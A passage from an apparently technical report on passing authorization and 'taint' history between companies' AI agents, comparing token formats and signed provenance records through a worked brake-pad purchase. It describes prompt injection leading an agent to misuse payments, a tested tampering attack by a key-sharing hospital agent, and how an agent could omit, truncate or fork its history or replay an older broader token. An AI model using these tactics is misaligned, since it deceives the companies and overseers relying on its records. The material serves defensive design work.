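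- t₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
- t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "at most 500 euros")
- t₂ = HMAC(t₁, "only with approval")

The token contains the identifier, the conditions and only the latest code. To add the second condition, the holder computes t₂ with t₁ as the key and replaces t₁ with t₂ in the token before passing it on. A later holder cannot recover t₁, so it cannot remove the second condition. The verifier, who has K, recomputes all the codes in order and compares the last one with the code in the token.

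Anyone who can check a macaroon can also forge one. If A gave K to both payment servers, C could make up a token and use it at D. *AIP* therefore describes macaroons as suitable only where the issuer trusts every verifier. The problem disappears if only the company that issues the token checks it. For example, C could issue A a macaroon for A's account, and A could add its conditions before giving the token to B. But A would then need an account with every payment server that B might choose.

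Biscuit solves the problem with public-key signatures. A Biscuit token is a series of signed blocks, each containing the public key that verifies the next one. A later holder can add a block but cannot remove or edit an earlier one. C needs only the issuer's public key to check the token, and C cannot use that key to create tokens of its own.

Conditions in a Biscuit are rules in Datalog, a simple logic language, and the verifier runs them against facts about the request. In the purchase, the rules could look like this (the names are invented, and amounts are in cents because Biscuit's Datalog lacks decimal numbers):

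```
// A's block
check if tool($t), ["send_payment"].contains($t);
check if amount($a), $a <= 50000;

// block that B's software adds after a web page
check if approval($who), ["company-a"].contains($who);
```

When B asks to pay 300 euros, C's software supplies two facts: the tool is `send_payment` and the amount is 30,000 cents. The first two checks succeed. The third fails unless C's software can also supply the fact that company A has approved the payment. C may accept the token only if every check succeeds.

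### Writing taint as a restriction

The third check enforces rule (1) without referring to taint. "This task has read outside text" has become "payment only with approval", the only consequence of the taint that matters to C. C needs no history and does not learn that B has been reading web pages.

C also benefits because restrictions only accumulate, much as taint does. If C's software does not support approvals, it supplies no approval fact, so the check fails and C refuses the payment, whereas an unfamiliar claim in a transaction token has no effect. E could not get around the check by adding a block stating that A has approved, because Biscuit does not let a fact in a later block satisfy an earlier check.

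C's software still needs a reliable way to find out whether A approved. AGNTCY sketches a token for this purpose, using the example of an engineer who allows an agent to restart a payment service. The token contains the person's name, the chain of agents, the A2A task id, the permitted action, the service it applies to and an expiry time. Only the holder of a particular key can use it. For the purchase, the permitted action would be a payment of 300 euros to Parts Direct. AGNTCY leaves the person's broader objective out of the token because it is free text that no server can check a request against. No software from AGNTCY issues such tokens yet.

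The other two rules are harder to write as restrictions. After paying 300 euros through C, B could narrow the token it uses at D to 200 euros, so that D refuses the second payment. Rule (2) is about messages to sellers, who don't check tokens, so a token restriction can't enforce it.

If B gives E a token and reads the web page a minute later, the token remains unrestricted. This is harmless if E never sees anything influenced by the page. But if B then sends E a message, the task's taint reaches E, and E's token stays unrestricted unless B's software replaces it.

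### The unrestricted copy

Attenuation creates a narrower token but leaves the old one valid. After B adds the approval check, it still has the token A issued, and C will accept that token because A's signature is genuine and the token doesn't require approval. C cannot tell that a narrower version exists.

A restriction therefore binds whoever receives the token next, but not the agent that added it. If B passes the narrowed token to E, E cannot make payments without approval. In the original purchase, however, B calls C and D itself, so it can avoid the new check that is meant to stop it. B can also avoid the narrowed budget by showing D the original token for 500 euros.

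How much this matters depends on whether A can trust B's operator and software. If it can, and worries only about planted text, B can keep its tokens in a program outside the model, which is also where Microsoft runs its checks for Copilot. That program adds the restriction whenever the agent has read external text, and the model never has access to the unrestricted copy. But if B's operator is dishonest or its software is faulty, the restriction gives A no protection, because it is then B's claim about its own history, and B can leave it out.

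Only A can write a condition that B cannot avoid, and A has to do so before it hands over the token. For rule (1) in this purchase, A could put the approval check in its own first block. A would lose little by doing this, since every payment in a sourcing task will need approval anyway. Where a task might well stay clean, A's check could accept either an approval or a statement, signed by a party A trusts, that the task has read no outside text, so B would gain nothing by failing to report such text.

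*AIP* recommends token lifetimes of under an hour in place of a system for revoking tokens, but this gives limited protection because an agent can read a page and make a payment within seconds. It would be safer for A to issue a separate token for each payment, valid once, at one server and for one amount, so that B never holds more authority than that payment needs. B would then have to contact A before each payment, as with the live query for the spending total.

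### AIP and its completion blocks

*AIP* builds its tokens on Biscuit. A token travels in an HTTP header for MCP calls and in the task's metadata for A2A. It can contain three kinds of block:

- An authority block from the person or system that starts the task lists the permitted tools, a budget ceiling, an expiry time and the maximum number of handovers.
- A delegation block from each agent that passes the task on names the recipient, narrows the permissions and states the purpose of the handover.
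- A completion block, which is optional, comes from the agent that did the work and records a fingerprint of the result, its status and the cost.

In the paper's example, a company gives its orchestrating agent access to all tools and a budget of $5. The orchestrator lets a research agent search and browse with a budget of 50 cents, and the research agent lets a short-lived helper search, but not browse, with a budget of 10 cents. The helper finishes and reports a cost of 3 cents.

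Each delegation block adds 340 to 380 bytes. After five handovers, the token is still below 2.5 kilobytes, which fits in an HTTP header, and checking it takes less than a millisecond. In a test with two agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the tokens added 2.35 milliseconds to an average total of 2,749. The test ran on one machine, so it left out delays between companies, but the cryptography added very little time compared with the model.

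The security test ran six attacks 100 times each. AIP rejected all 600 attempts, and an unsigned setup rejected none. An ordinary signed JWT stopped four of the attacks: the use of a tool outside the permitted list, an expired token, a token signed with the wrong key and an altered token. It did not stop a handover beyond the permitted depth or a handover with no stated purpose.

These figures are weak evidence of how AIP would fare against a real attacker. Its author designed the attacks, and repeating an attack on deterministic code mostly confirms the first result. The two attacks that only AIP stopped violate rules that AIP introduced, and a plain JWT has no field for either. The rule on stating a purpose requires only non-empty text, so one meaningless word would pass. The paper leaves a comparison with a real OAuth system to future work. None of the six attacks involves an agent presenting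 its older, broader token, and the paper acknowledges that AIP does not stop anyone from replaying a valid token before it expires.

The completion block is the most relevant part for a history-dependent rule because it is one of the few standard places in these tokens to record what an agent has already done. If C added one to record its payment of 300 euros, B could show D the extended token, and D would know that only 200 were left. But the agent normally reports on its own work, and its signature shows who made the report without showing that it is true. AIP allows the delegating agent or an outside party to confirm the report but doesn't require either to do so. B could also show D the copy of the token from before the payment, which has no completion block.

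### The hospital agent with the shared key

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026), from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), tests how far such evidence holds up over several A2A hops, using an invented health insurance claim with four agents. A reimbursement client starts the request, and the patient's agent writes an authorization that specifies the maximum amount, beneficiary, insurance coverage, treatment and permitted action. The hospital's agent validates the claim, and the insurer's agent decides on it.

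The team ran the same workflow with four levels of protection, C0 to C3, each including the previous ones. These labels are unrelated to company C.

| Level | What it adds | Median processing time | Message size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C0 | nothing, only the A2A workflow | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | signed information about the current caller | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | evidence of the original authorization, for the whole path | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
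| C3 | a signature on each request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

C1 uses Secure Passport, a sample A2A extension that lets a caller attach its identifier, an optional session identifier, structured data and an optional signature. The prototype makes the signature mandatory. The hospital agent's data include its validation result and the name of the agent that called it, so this is a small history claim. The claim covers only the latest caller, but the insurer needs more to judge whether the patient's agent authorized the payment.

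C2 therefore adds a separate record containing a fingerprint of the authorization, the path so far, an expiry time and a number that the verifier accepts only once. An HMAC protects the record, and all the agents that create or verify it share the key. In C3, each agent also signs its own request with its private key. The signature covers the text, the record and the hospital's validation result.

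The team then tried 15 manipulations, such as impersonating a sender, changing the amount or the beneficiary, inserting an unauthorized agent into the path and resending an old request. The prototype rejected 14. The one it accepted added reimbursement approval to the permissions the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent. The path check compares only the order of the participants and the final destination, so it did not detect the added permission. This test covered the path check alone, and an outsider would have needed the shared key to carry out the attack on the full system.

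The prototype also accepted all 400 legitimate runs and rejected all 500 runs of five attacks. Donno and colleagues note that this shows consistent behaviour on the attacks they built, not how many attacks the system would catch in general. The times exclude network delay, and 5 percent of the runs at the highest level took more than 13 milliseconds.

In the most revealing test, the hospital's agent had the shared key, which it needs anyway to extend the path, and used it to tamper with the authorization. The patient's agent had authorized at most 120 euros. The hospital's agent changed the maximum to 9,000, recomputed the authorization's fingerprint, added its own legitimate entry to the path, and computed a new HMAC over everything. It then signed the request with its own private key. The request passed every check, including the insurer's own application checks.

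The HMAC worked as designed. It proves that somebody with the key produced the record, but the hospital's agent has the key, so it does not show that the patient's agent wrote 120. A shared key protects a statement from changes by outsiders, but not from changes by others who hold the key. If the four companies in the purchase shared a key, B could raise A's limit of 500 euros or change "tainted" to "clean", and C would accept the result.

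If the patient had signed the amount, the insurer could have noticed the change, because the hospital's agent cannot produce the patient's signature. Donno and colleagues recommend keeping the originator's signature along the whole path, having each agent sign its own handover, or using tokens whose scope an intermediary can only narrow. Each option makes key management or policy enforcement harder than it is with a single shared secret.

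Two simplifications in the experiment would matter in the purchase. The experiment's path is fixed and known to everyone, whereas B chooses sellers and payment servers as it goes. Each agent also stores the one-time numbers it has seen in its own memory, loses them when it restarts, and does not share them with other machines. The experiment did not cover restarts or multiple verifiers. If C and D each kept such a list, a one-time authorization could be used once at each.

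### A compromised issuer

Public-key tokens solve the hospital's problem but make security depend more on whoever signs the first block. *AIP* has no defence against an attacker who obtains that party's private key. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) claim that *InterSAGE*, their proposed set of security protocols for agents, limits the damage. An agent's developer signs the widest set of permissions the agent may ever have. The company that operates the agent signs a subset, and each later step can only narrow it further. A verifier computes the overlap of all the sets. An attacker who steals the operator's key can therefore give the agent any permission on the developer's list, but no others.

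Zou and colleagues count this as a third kind of attack that AIP misses, besides the two that plain JWTs miss. The claim holds for AIP's design, which has a single issuer at the start of the chain. How much the developer's list helps depends on how restrictive it is. The developer of A's purchasing agent would have to allow payments but would not know about A's limit of 500 euros, so a thief with A's key could still remove the limit. In the paper's own comparison, InterSAGE's guarantee only partly survives such a theft. The paper presents an architecture and leaves proofs and measurements to later publications.

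InterSAGE excludes prompt injection that leads an agent to misuse permissions it legitimately holds, which is the case that rule (1) guards against.

### Authority claims and history claims

These tokens work much better for authority than for history. A's signature is enough to validate an authority claim such as "B may pay up to 500 euros on A's behalf until noon," because A has the right to decide this. A signature on a history claim such as "The task has read no outside text" shows who is responsible for the statement but not whether it is true. For most of the purchase, only B can observe what the task reads.

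The formats leave different amounts of room for such statements.

| Format | What it can record about earlier steps | Who vouches for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token exchange | names of earlier agents | the last authorization server |
| Transaction token | details of the original request | the token service of one company |
| Identity chaining | optionally, servers already called, in no fixed format | the last authorization server |
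| Macaroon or Biscuit | nothing by default, only conditions for later use | – |
| AIP | each handover and its purpose, optionally a result and its cost | the agent that delegated or did the work |
| NTNU prototype | the path and the hospital's validation result | for the path, anyone with the shared key; for the result, the hospital's agent |

None of these formats has a standard field for what a task has read or how much it has spent in total. Research on them has mostly examined other properties. Donno and colleagues compare their prototype with six other designs on request authentication, the origin of authority, delegation over several hops, protection against replay, narrowing, and testing with A2A. *AIP* compares eleven approaches on seven properties. The only one that concerns the past is whether a token ties an outcome to its authorization, and by the paper's own assessment, no earlier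 approach had that property.

B and C can define a history claim themselves. With identity chaining, B's authorization server could add the following to the grant it signs for C (the field names and values are invented):

```json
"task_history": {
  "task": "company-a:7731",
  "read_outside_text": true,
  "spent_eur": 300,
  "as_of": "2026-10-07T10:04:00Z"
}
```

C's authorization server would copy the claim into the access token, and the payment server would read it there. The task identifier comes from A, so C can ask A about the task. The timestamp lets C refuse a claim that is too old.

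As with any unproven claim, C can act on `read_outside_text` when its value is `true`. It can treat `spent_eur` only as a minimum, because B's authorization server may have no record of payments that E makes for the task. To check the figure, C would need a record of each payment, signed by the server that carried it out.

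## Signing and linking records of each step

When B tells D that the task has cost 300 euros so far, D has only B's word for a payment that C made. D would have better evidence if every company signed a record of its own steps and each record referred to the ones before it. D could then check C's signature on the record of the payment.

### What one record contains

A record of a step names the party that took it, the task, the action, the time and the result. In place of the data involved, it can contain a hash, the short fingerprint that a function such as SHA-256 computes from a text of any length. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, and nobody knows a way to find two texts with the same one. C's record of its payment could look like this (the values are invented):

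```json
{
  "signer": "pay.company-c.example",
  "task": "company-a:7731",
  "action": "send_payment",
  "payee": "Parts Direct",
  "amount_eur": 300,
  "status": "succeeded",
  "time": "2026-10-07T10:03:00Z",
  "parents": ["sha256:6b1f..."],
  "signature": "eyJhbGci..."
}
```

C signs every field except the signature itself. It first puts the fields into a fixed order and spacing, because the same data written differently would produce a different hash and the signature check would fail. Anyone with C's public key can then detect a change to the amount or the payee.

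The `parents` field contains the hash of the record that led to the payment, here B's record of choosing a seller. That hash covers B's whole record, including its signature and its own `parents` field, so C's signature indirectly covers every earlier record reachable through these links. The records form a chain if each has one parent and one successor, or a graph if work branches.

### The purchase as a graph

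Suppose all four companies keep such records. The purchase then produces six of them.

| Record | Signed by | Statement | Parents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B may buy brake pads for at most 500 euros | none |
| 2 | B | read a web page with part prices | 1 |
| 3 | B | chose two sellers | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | C | paid 300 euros | 3 |
| 5 | D | paid 300 euros | 3 |
| 6 | B | returned the finished order to A | 4 and 5 |

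Records 4 and 5 branch from record 3, and record 6 joins the two branches. The links can never form a loop because nobody can hash a record that does not exist yet.

C needs records 1 to 3 along with B's request to apply rule (1), which allows payment after outside text only with a person's approval. C follows the links backwards, finds the web page in record 2 and asks for an approval. A task is tainted if any path leads from a record of outside text to the requested action. D gets the same answer from the same three records.

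The graph can also be used to check the stricter version of the rule, in which the approval must come after the last outside page. If A signs an approval that lists record 2 as a parent, the approval must have come after record 2, whatever the companies' clocks show.

Rule (3), the limit of 500 euros, is harder to check. Neither payment led to the other, so record 4 is not an ancestor of record 5. When D follows the links back from its own payment, it finds no earlier spending, even if every company has been honest. B could make the payments one after the other and list the first as a parent of the second, but that link would show only their order in time, and D would depend on B to include it. A sees both payments in the history of record 6, but only after the sellers have their money.

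B can freely change records 2 and 3 only until another company signs a record that builds on them. After that, the links expose the change. If B deletes record 2 to hide the web page and signs a new record 3 without it, C's record 4 still contains the hash of the old record 3, and B cannot produce C's signature on a new record 4. Anyone who holds record 4 and the new record 3 can see that the hash does not match. C's signature does not mean that C agrees with record 3, or has even read it.

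### Tokens that name their parent tasks

*Execution Context Tokens for Distributed Agentic Workflows* (Nennemann, 2026) proposes a format much like this one. Each token is a JWT that records a single task, and an agent sends it to the next agent in an HTTP header. The agent that did the task signs the token with the same private key it uses to identify itself to other programs. Nennemann forbids shared keys, which rules out the hospital agent's attack in Donno and colleagues' experiment.

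The token names the action, such as `process_payment`, and lists its parent tasks in a field called `par`. It can also include hashes of the input and output. In Nennemann's example, an agent at an investment bank analyses portfolio risk while an agent at a credit rating agency, in a different trust domain, assesses a rating. The bank's compliance agent lists both tasks as parents, and the agent that makes the trade lists the compliance check as a parent. A receiver verifies the signatures and looks up every parent, and it must refuse the request if a parent is missing or the links form a loop.

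However, the entries in `par` are identifiers, which do not fix what the parent records contain. B could sign two records with the same identifier, one that mentions the web page and one that does not, and record 3 would match both. Receivers reject an identifier they have seen before, but C and D would each have seen it only once. If the links were hashes, record 3 could match only one of the two versions.

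The tokens are also short-lived, which suits a request better than a history. Nennemann recommends that a token expire after 5 to 15 minutes, and a receiver must reject an expired one. If B reads the page at ten and a person at A approves the payment at eleven, the record of the page is too old for C to accept. The token must also name its intended recipients, but when B reads the page, it does not yet know that it will pay through C. B could sign a fresh record just before each payment, but that would give it another chance to change what it reports. Without fresh records, the four companies would need a shared ledger, preferably run by a party independent of the agents, as Nennemann recommends.

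C must not treat these records as permission, because neither the draft's tokens nor a particular set of parents ever grants authority. C could refuse a payment because of record 2, but to go ahead with one it would need A's approval in another form, such as a signed token of the kind AGNTCY describes.

### A long log and one short hash

Sending every ancestor record works for six records but becomes awkward for a task with hundreds. *Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) keeps the records in a log outside the token and puts a single hash in the token. The records follow content through a series of agents and filters. Filters are programs that check or rewrite text between agents, such as safety models or tools that enforce a data format.

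Each agent or filter signs the hashes of what it received and what it produced. If a filter follows fixed rules, its record also identifies the rule, so that an auditor can rerun it and compare the results. The records are meant to settle disputes. For example, planted text might make one agent produce a harmful instruction, which a safety filter misses and a second agent carries out. If the first agent's operator then claims that its agent never wrote the instruction, a signed output hash that matches the instruction shows that the claim is false.

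The single hash in the token is a Merkle root, which changes if any record in the log changes. To compute it, the log's software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash is left.

With 64 records, this takes six rounds, which leave 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1 hash. Proving that a record belongs to the log requires only the hash it is paired with in each round, or six 32-byte hashes (192 bytes). C hashes the record, combines the result with the six supplied hashes in turn and compares the final hash with the root in B's token.

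A signed receipt in the format from *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) takes 467 bytes. At that size, all 64 records take 29,888 bytes, whereas one record and its proof take 659. With 1,024 records, the proof grows to ten hashes, or 320 bytes, and the full set grows to 478 kilobytes. The hashes take more space when written as text, as in a JWT, but the proof is still far smaller than the log.

The saving applies only to facts that a single record can prove, such as a person's approval. C needs all 64 records to check that the task has read no outside text, and so does anyone adding up the payments. With them, C can recompute the root and confirm that nobody has removed a record since the authorization server signed the token. This check does not show whether B left a record out of the log from the start.

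Krishnan and colleagues would not require most servers to do this. For reading data, a server need only check that the token contains a root, but they recommend a full check for operations such as transfers. The root changes as the log grows, so each new token contains a different one, and no field states how many records a root covers. An auditor who later rebuilds the tree from the finished log will therefore not reproduce an earlier token's root, although under the instructions a mismatch counts as tampering. The auditor can instead recompute the root for the first record, the first two and so on until one matches.

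The chain fits the purchase poorly because each record's input must be the previous record's output. B's agent chose the sellers using both A's order and the web page, and a chain with one predecessor per record cannot show both. The companies would also have to share one log, and the team leaves open who would run it for competing companies.

Hashes in a shared log can reveal short secrets. If a record contains the hash of A's price ceiling and nothing else, a seller with access to the log can hash every whole number up to 10,000 almost instantly and see which one matches. Krishnan and colleagues recommend adding random characters to short content before hashing it.

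A companion proposal, the actor chain by Prasad and colleagues, records who passed the task on. Such chains usually have three to five entries, so the names can stay in the token. In the stronger of its two versions, each agent signs a proof of its own step, and the token carries a running hash of all the proofs. An agent joins the chain only when it uses a token to act towards the next party. C and D only receive requests, so they would never appear, though the draft lets a receiver sign that it accepted a request. The draft does not cover branches or the safety of the content.

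Other individual IETF drafts add similar signatures to the list of agents in an exchanged token. In *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), a chain of signed receipts shows which authorization server added each agent. In a related draft, each agent signs for its own participation. C can learn from these signatures that B handled the task, but not that B's agent opened a web page.

### Whose key signs

The value of a history depends on how many independent parties have signed it. *HDP* (Human Delegation Provenance; Dalugoda, 2026) is meant to let a server at the end of a chain of agents verify that a person authorized the task. Its token starts with that person's identity and the purpose in plain language. It can also list the permitted tools and limit the number of handovers. Each agent then appends an entry with its name, the time and a short summary of what it is about to do. The signature on an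 entry covers the person's authorization and all earlier entries, so changing the second entry invalidates it and every later one. Dalugoda estimates that a token with ten entries is 4 to 8 kilobytes in size and takes less than 2 milliseconds to verify.

In version 0.1, all signatures use the issuer's key, so, as Dalugoda acknowledges, a signature shows that the issuer recorded an entry, not that the named agent wrote it. This leaves A with two poor options for the purchase. If A gives B its private key, B can rewrite the limits and the history, as the hospital's agent did with its shared key. If A keeps the key, B has to ask A to sign each handover, even though the protocol's main attraction is that anyone can verify a token without contacting another party. Version 0.2 is supposed to give each agent its own key.

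Pidlisnyi (2026), in *Agent Passport System (APS)*, divides the signing between the agent and the gateway that controls it. For each action there are up to three records:

1. The agent signs what it intends to do.
2. The gateway signs its decision, which is to permit the action, deny it or permit a narrower one.
3. If the action goes ahead, the gateway signs the result it observed.

The second and third records each contain the hash of the previous record. The decision also includes a hash of the authority, policy and spending total that the gateway used, so an auditor who later obtains these can check whether they are the ones the gateway claimed. A permit is valid for one action and expires. If the result is "unknown", Zhu and Wang's method would keep counting the payment against the limit.

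How much these records prove in the purchase depends on who runs the gateway. If B runs it, B signs all three records and D has to trust B again. Pidlisnyi lets the verifier name the gateway it expects, so A could insist on one it trusts. A verifier that names none must report this point as not established.

Figuera criticizes records made by agents and their operators in general, because these parties are reporting on their own conduct. In Figuera's Sello protocol, the service that receives a call signs the receipt. C would record its payment to Parts Direct, encrypt the receipt with a public key that A has placed in B's token, and publish it in a public log. B has neither C's signing key nor A's decryption key, so it cannot forge or read the receipt. On a laptop, making a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28, excluding network delays.

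This gives A independent evidence of both payments, but D cannot use C's receipt directly because only A can read it. If A reads the receipts as they arrive, it can keep a running total and answer D's questions. The receipt contains a hash of the payment request, so C would have to add the amount in an optional, service-defined field. Services also have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts current adoption at zero.

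### Where a record could mention taint

None of these formats has a field for taint. The table lists the closest substitute in each, along with the format's status and any code.

| Format | Proposed by | Closest thing to taint | Standing | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Execution Context Tokens | Nennemann | name of the action, or a free extension field | expired draft, last revised 25 February 2026 | none named in the draft |
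| Intent chain | Krishnan and colleagues | which filters the content passed | draft of March 2026 with an expiry date of 19 September | a short sample function |
| Actor chain | Prasad and colleagues | none, only names of agents | draft of June 2026, valid until 17 December | test data in the draft |
| HDP | Dalugoda | free-text summary of each step | draft of March 2026 | TypeScript package, Python add-ons for CrewAI and MCP |
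| Agent Passport System | Pidlisnyi | hash of a separate document | active draft of 28 September 2026 | JavaScript and Python packages |
| Sello | Figuera | fields that the service defines | research paper | reference implementation |

The drafts are individual submissions, which anyone can post, and the IETF has not endorsed them. The Agent Passport System is the most developed, but it changes quickly. An older release on PyPI's *Agent Passport System* page had four receipt types with different names, so a company should check what its version produces. Donno and colleagues classed the system's connection to A2A as experimental.

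A and B do not need a taint field if C knows B's names for actions. C can treat any record with the action `fetch_web_page` as a source of taint and use the links to work out which other records are tainted. This is safer than a field marked "tainted" or "clean" because B's software does not have to judge taint. The method fails when a tool's name does not show where its data came from, as when a file reader opens a page B saved the day before.

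The extension field in Execution Context Tokens has the same weakness as A2A's extensions: software that does not recognize the content must ignore it. HDP records how confidential the task's data may be and whether the task may use the network, but the person sets both at the start and nobody may change them afterwards, so they cannot show that the agent has since read the price ceiling. The Agent Passport System's record format is closed, so B can refer to a list of labels only by its hash, and C has to obtain the list separately.

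### What a valid history leaves out

A signed record can still be false. Even C could sign a record of a payment it never made. Figuera suggests comparing records from several services, since a real purchase normally leaves receipts at more than one, but does not offer this as a guarantee. Pidlisnyi states that a link to an earlier record does not prove when something happened or that the history is complete.

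*The Case of the Fake Picasso* (Hasan, Sion and Winslett, 2009) describes a way to detect forgery in a digital document's history. Everyone who edits the document adds a signed record with a checksum that covers the previous record. A dishonest editor acting alone cannot add or remove other people's records at the beginning or in the middle of the history without detection. In tests on typical workloads, keeping these records slowed programs by 1 to 13 percent. The method protects only records that exist and have later records after them, so B still has several ways to mislead C and D.

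The first is omission. B never writes record 2 and gives record 3 the single parent 1. Every signature is valid and every link fits, because the history never contained the web page. Nennemann accepts that no mechanism can force an agent to declare everything that influenced it. Only a party that observed the event, such as a gateway between B's agent and the web, could supply the missing record. Such a gateway has no record of actions that don't pass through it, and Pidlisnyi forbids verifiers to treat a missing record as proof that nothing happened.

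A log can leave records out of its response even when they exist. Suppose A queries a log for all receipts from the task and receives ten out of twenty. All ten pass every check, and nothing in them indicates that others are missing.

B can also remove the latest records without breaking any link, because no later record refers to them. Verification detects the removal of an entry only if another entry follows it, although Dalugoda claims that it detects the removal of any entry. An HDP token without its last entry is identical to the token before the agent added that entry. Numbering the records does not help, because 1, 2, 3 has no gap when record 4 is missing. B could therefore show D a true history that ends just before the payment through C. To detect this, D would need to ask C or A for the latest record, but B decides whether D knows that C is involved.

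Finally, B can show different histories to different parties. It might sign a version of record 3 that includes the web page and send it to A, then sign another without the page and send it to C. In a chain, two different successors of the same record are evidence of cheating, but in a graph they look like ordinary branches. B's records would therefore need to form their own numbered chain within the larger graph. Two different records with the same number, both signed by B, would then prove that B had given two accounts.

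That proof exists only if somebody sees both versions. C and D might never communicate, and A2A gives neither of them the other's name. They could send what they received to A, or rely on a public log that independent witnesses confirm.

### Proofs about a history that stays hidden

The records that B must show C to prove its compliance also reveal which sellers B considered. Chiesa and Tromer (2010), in *Proof-Carrying Data and Hearsay Arguments from Signature Cards*, proposed attaching to each message a proof that the message and everything leading up to it followed a given rule. The receiver checks that one proof without examining the history.

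For the purchase, the rule could be the automaton for rules (1) and (3), whose state is one taint bit and a running total:

1. A signs the starting state, which is "clean, 0 euros spent".
2. B's software reads the web page. It computes the new state, "tainted, 0 euros", and a proof that this state follows correctly from the one A signed.
3. A person at A approves a payment of 300 euros. B's software computes the state "tainted, 300 euros" and a new proof. This one states that the approval is genuine, that the total is within the limit and that the previous proof was valid.
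4. C checks only the latest proof.

Each proof shows that the one before it is valid, so the last proof covers all the steps but stays short however many there are. In the 2010 construction, every party needs a signature card, a simple trusted device that signs the data given to it. Later constructions need no card and use zero-knowledge proofs, which show the receiver that a statement is true without revealing anything else. C would learn that the payment follows A's rules without finding out which pages B read or what else B bought.

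The proof shows that B's software applied the rule correctly to the events it recorded, but not that the record is accurate or complete. If B leaves out the web page in step 2, the state remains "clean", and B can produce a valid proof that an unapproved payment followed the rule. The rule can require a signature on each input, such as A's approval, but signatures on the recorded pages do not reveal that one is missing.

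B could close this gap only by proving that its model wrote the payment request from exactly the recorded inputs. The proof would have to cover the model's computation, which takes billions of operations for each word. Producing a proof takes far more computing than the work it describes, often by a factor of thousands or more. That may be acceptable for an automaton that compares two numbers and checks a few signatures, but for a large model that works through dozens of pages, the proof would cost far more than a set of brake pads.

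D also cannot tell from the proofs whether another branch of the history exists. From a state with nothing spent, B can prove a payment of 300 euros through C, then go back to the same state and prove a payment of 300 euros through D. Both proofs are valid because each history stays below 500 euros, and D can discover the payment through C only by asking A or C.

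## Checking incoming history and deciding when some is missing

When B's payment request reaches company C, C has seconds to answer and cannot verify that B's history is complete. It can still run a fixed sequence of checks and know what each one proves. The request may come with a token, signed records, an approval from A and labels in `_meta`, but more often it will have none of these because no standard requires them. C therefore also needs a rule for missing history.

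### The receiver's procedure

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, set out a six-step check for a tool that an agent reaches through a chain of other agents. Donno and colleagues built a similar sequence into their insurance prototype, where the first failed check stops a request before the receiving agent's own code runs. With the spending total and the handover of history added, C has eight steps:

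1. Authenticate the caller. C confirms that the sender is B and holds the private key that goes with the token, so a thief who copies the token cannot use it.
2. Verify the signatures on the token, the records and any approval, and check that the hashes linking the records match.
3. Check whether C trusts each signer for the kind of claim it signed.
4. Check freshness and replay. C rejects claims that are too old and one-time numbers it has already accepted.
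5. Tie the claims to the request. The task, payee and amount in the claims must match the payment B is asking for.
6. Merge the claims with what C's own log shows about the task.
7. Apply the rule to the merged state, in ordinary code outside any language model.
8. Record the outcome and pass the updated history on to whoever acts next.

Software that skips step 3 takes every validly signed statement as true. C should instead keep a list of whom it believes about what:

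| Claim | Whom C can believe |
| --- | --- |
| The task has read outside text | B, or any other company that handled the task |
| The task has read no outside text | a party A trusts that saw everything B's agent read |
| A person at A approved this payment | A |
| C has paid 300 euros in this task | C's own log |
| D has paid 300 euros in this task | D, or A if D reports to it |
| 200 euros remain | A, if every payment server has to ask A first |

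Step 5 detects genuine documents that do not belong together. In Donno and colleagues' prototype, the agent named in the caller's data must have signed the request, the path must end at the checking agent, and the authorization must match the hash in the protected record. Without such checks, B could attach last week's approval for another seller to today's payment, and every signature would still be valid.

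In step 6, C treats the task as tainted if either B's token or C's own log marks it as tainted. An earlier warning in C's log therefore overrides a clean token from B. For spending, C uses the larger of its own total and B's figure, because either may be missing payments.

Khan and Syed write step 7 as an intersection of sets:

allowed now = granted by A ∩ allowed in this branch of the task ∩ allowed by policy, given the condition of the agents involved

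An intersection is never larger than any of the sets being intersected, so no report about the task, true or false, can let B do more than A allowed. The answer covers only one request, so if B asks again a minute later, C decides again using whatever it knows by then. Khan and Syed give a formal model and worked examples but no measurements, and they assume that the checking software and the delegation records are sound.

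The procedure does not make a message safe to read, because an authenticated message can still contain malicious instructions, as *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) points out. The paper proposes labeling the content with its verified source and keeping that label attached after delivery. A could do this with the finished order it gets back from B.

### The 300 euros at company C

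Suppose B's authorization server signs a `task_history` claim, and A keeps the spending total and answers questions about it. B's request arrives at 10:02.

| Step | What C finds |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Caller | B, with the right key |
| 2. Signatures | valid, from A on the order and from B's server on the history claim |
| 3. Trust | C accepts `read_outside_text: true` from B but does not rely on `spent_eur: 0` |
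| 4. Freshness | the claim is 40 seconds old, and the token's number is new to C |
| 5. Request | task, payee and amount match, but there is no approval |
| 6. Own log | no earlier payment or warning for this task |
| 7. Rule | tainted and unapproved, so C does not pay |
| 8. Outcome | C records the refusal and tells B what is missing |

A refusal that doesn't say what is missing would leave B's agent guessing. *A Layered Requirements Mapping for Cross-Organization Agent Delegation* (Rampalli, 2026) describes a machine-readable refusal, an HTTP 428 response that names the missing evidence. B's software can then request the approval without using its model to decide what to do.

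A person at A approves a payment of 300 euros to Parts Direct, and B repeats the request with the approval attached. C runs all eight steps again. Rule (1) now permits the payment, so C asks A to set aside 300 of the 500 euros. A agrees, and C pays, signs a record and sends it to both A and B. When B then tries to pay through D, A's total stops the second payment.

*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), a list of requirements for passing authority between companies, allows C to mark the approval as used only when C goes ahead with the payment. If C marked it as used during the check, planted text could make B's agent ask for 301 euros first. C would refuse because the amount is wrong, but the approval would be gone, and a person at A would have to approve again. An attacker could repeat this at will, and C's log would show only correct refusals. C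 may reserve the approval during the check if every refusal releases it.

Two other cases need a decision in advance. If C's service runs on several machines that lose contact with each other, Reece requires them to refuse rather than risk accepting one approval twice. If a payment ends with an unknown outcome, C has to find out what happened to it and cannot treat the old approval as permission to try again.

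### Taint reports and clean claims

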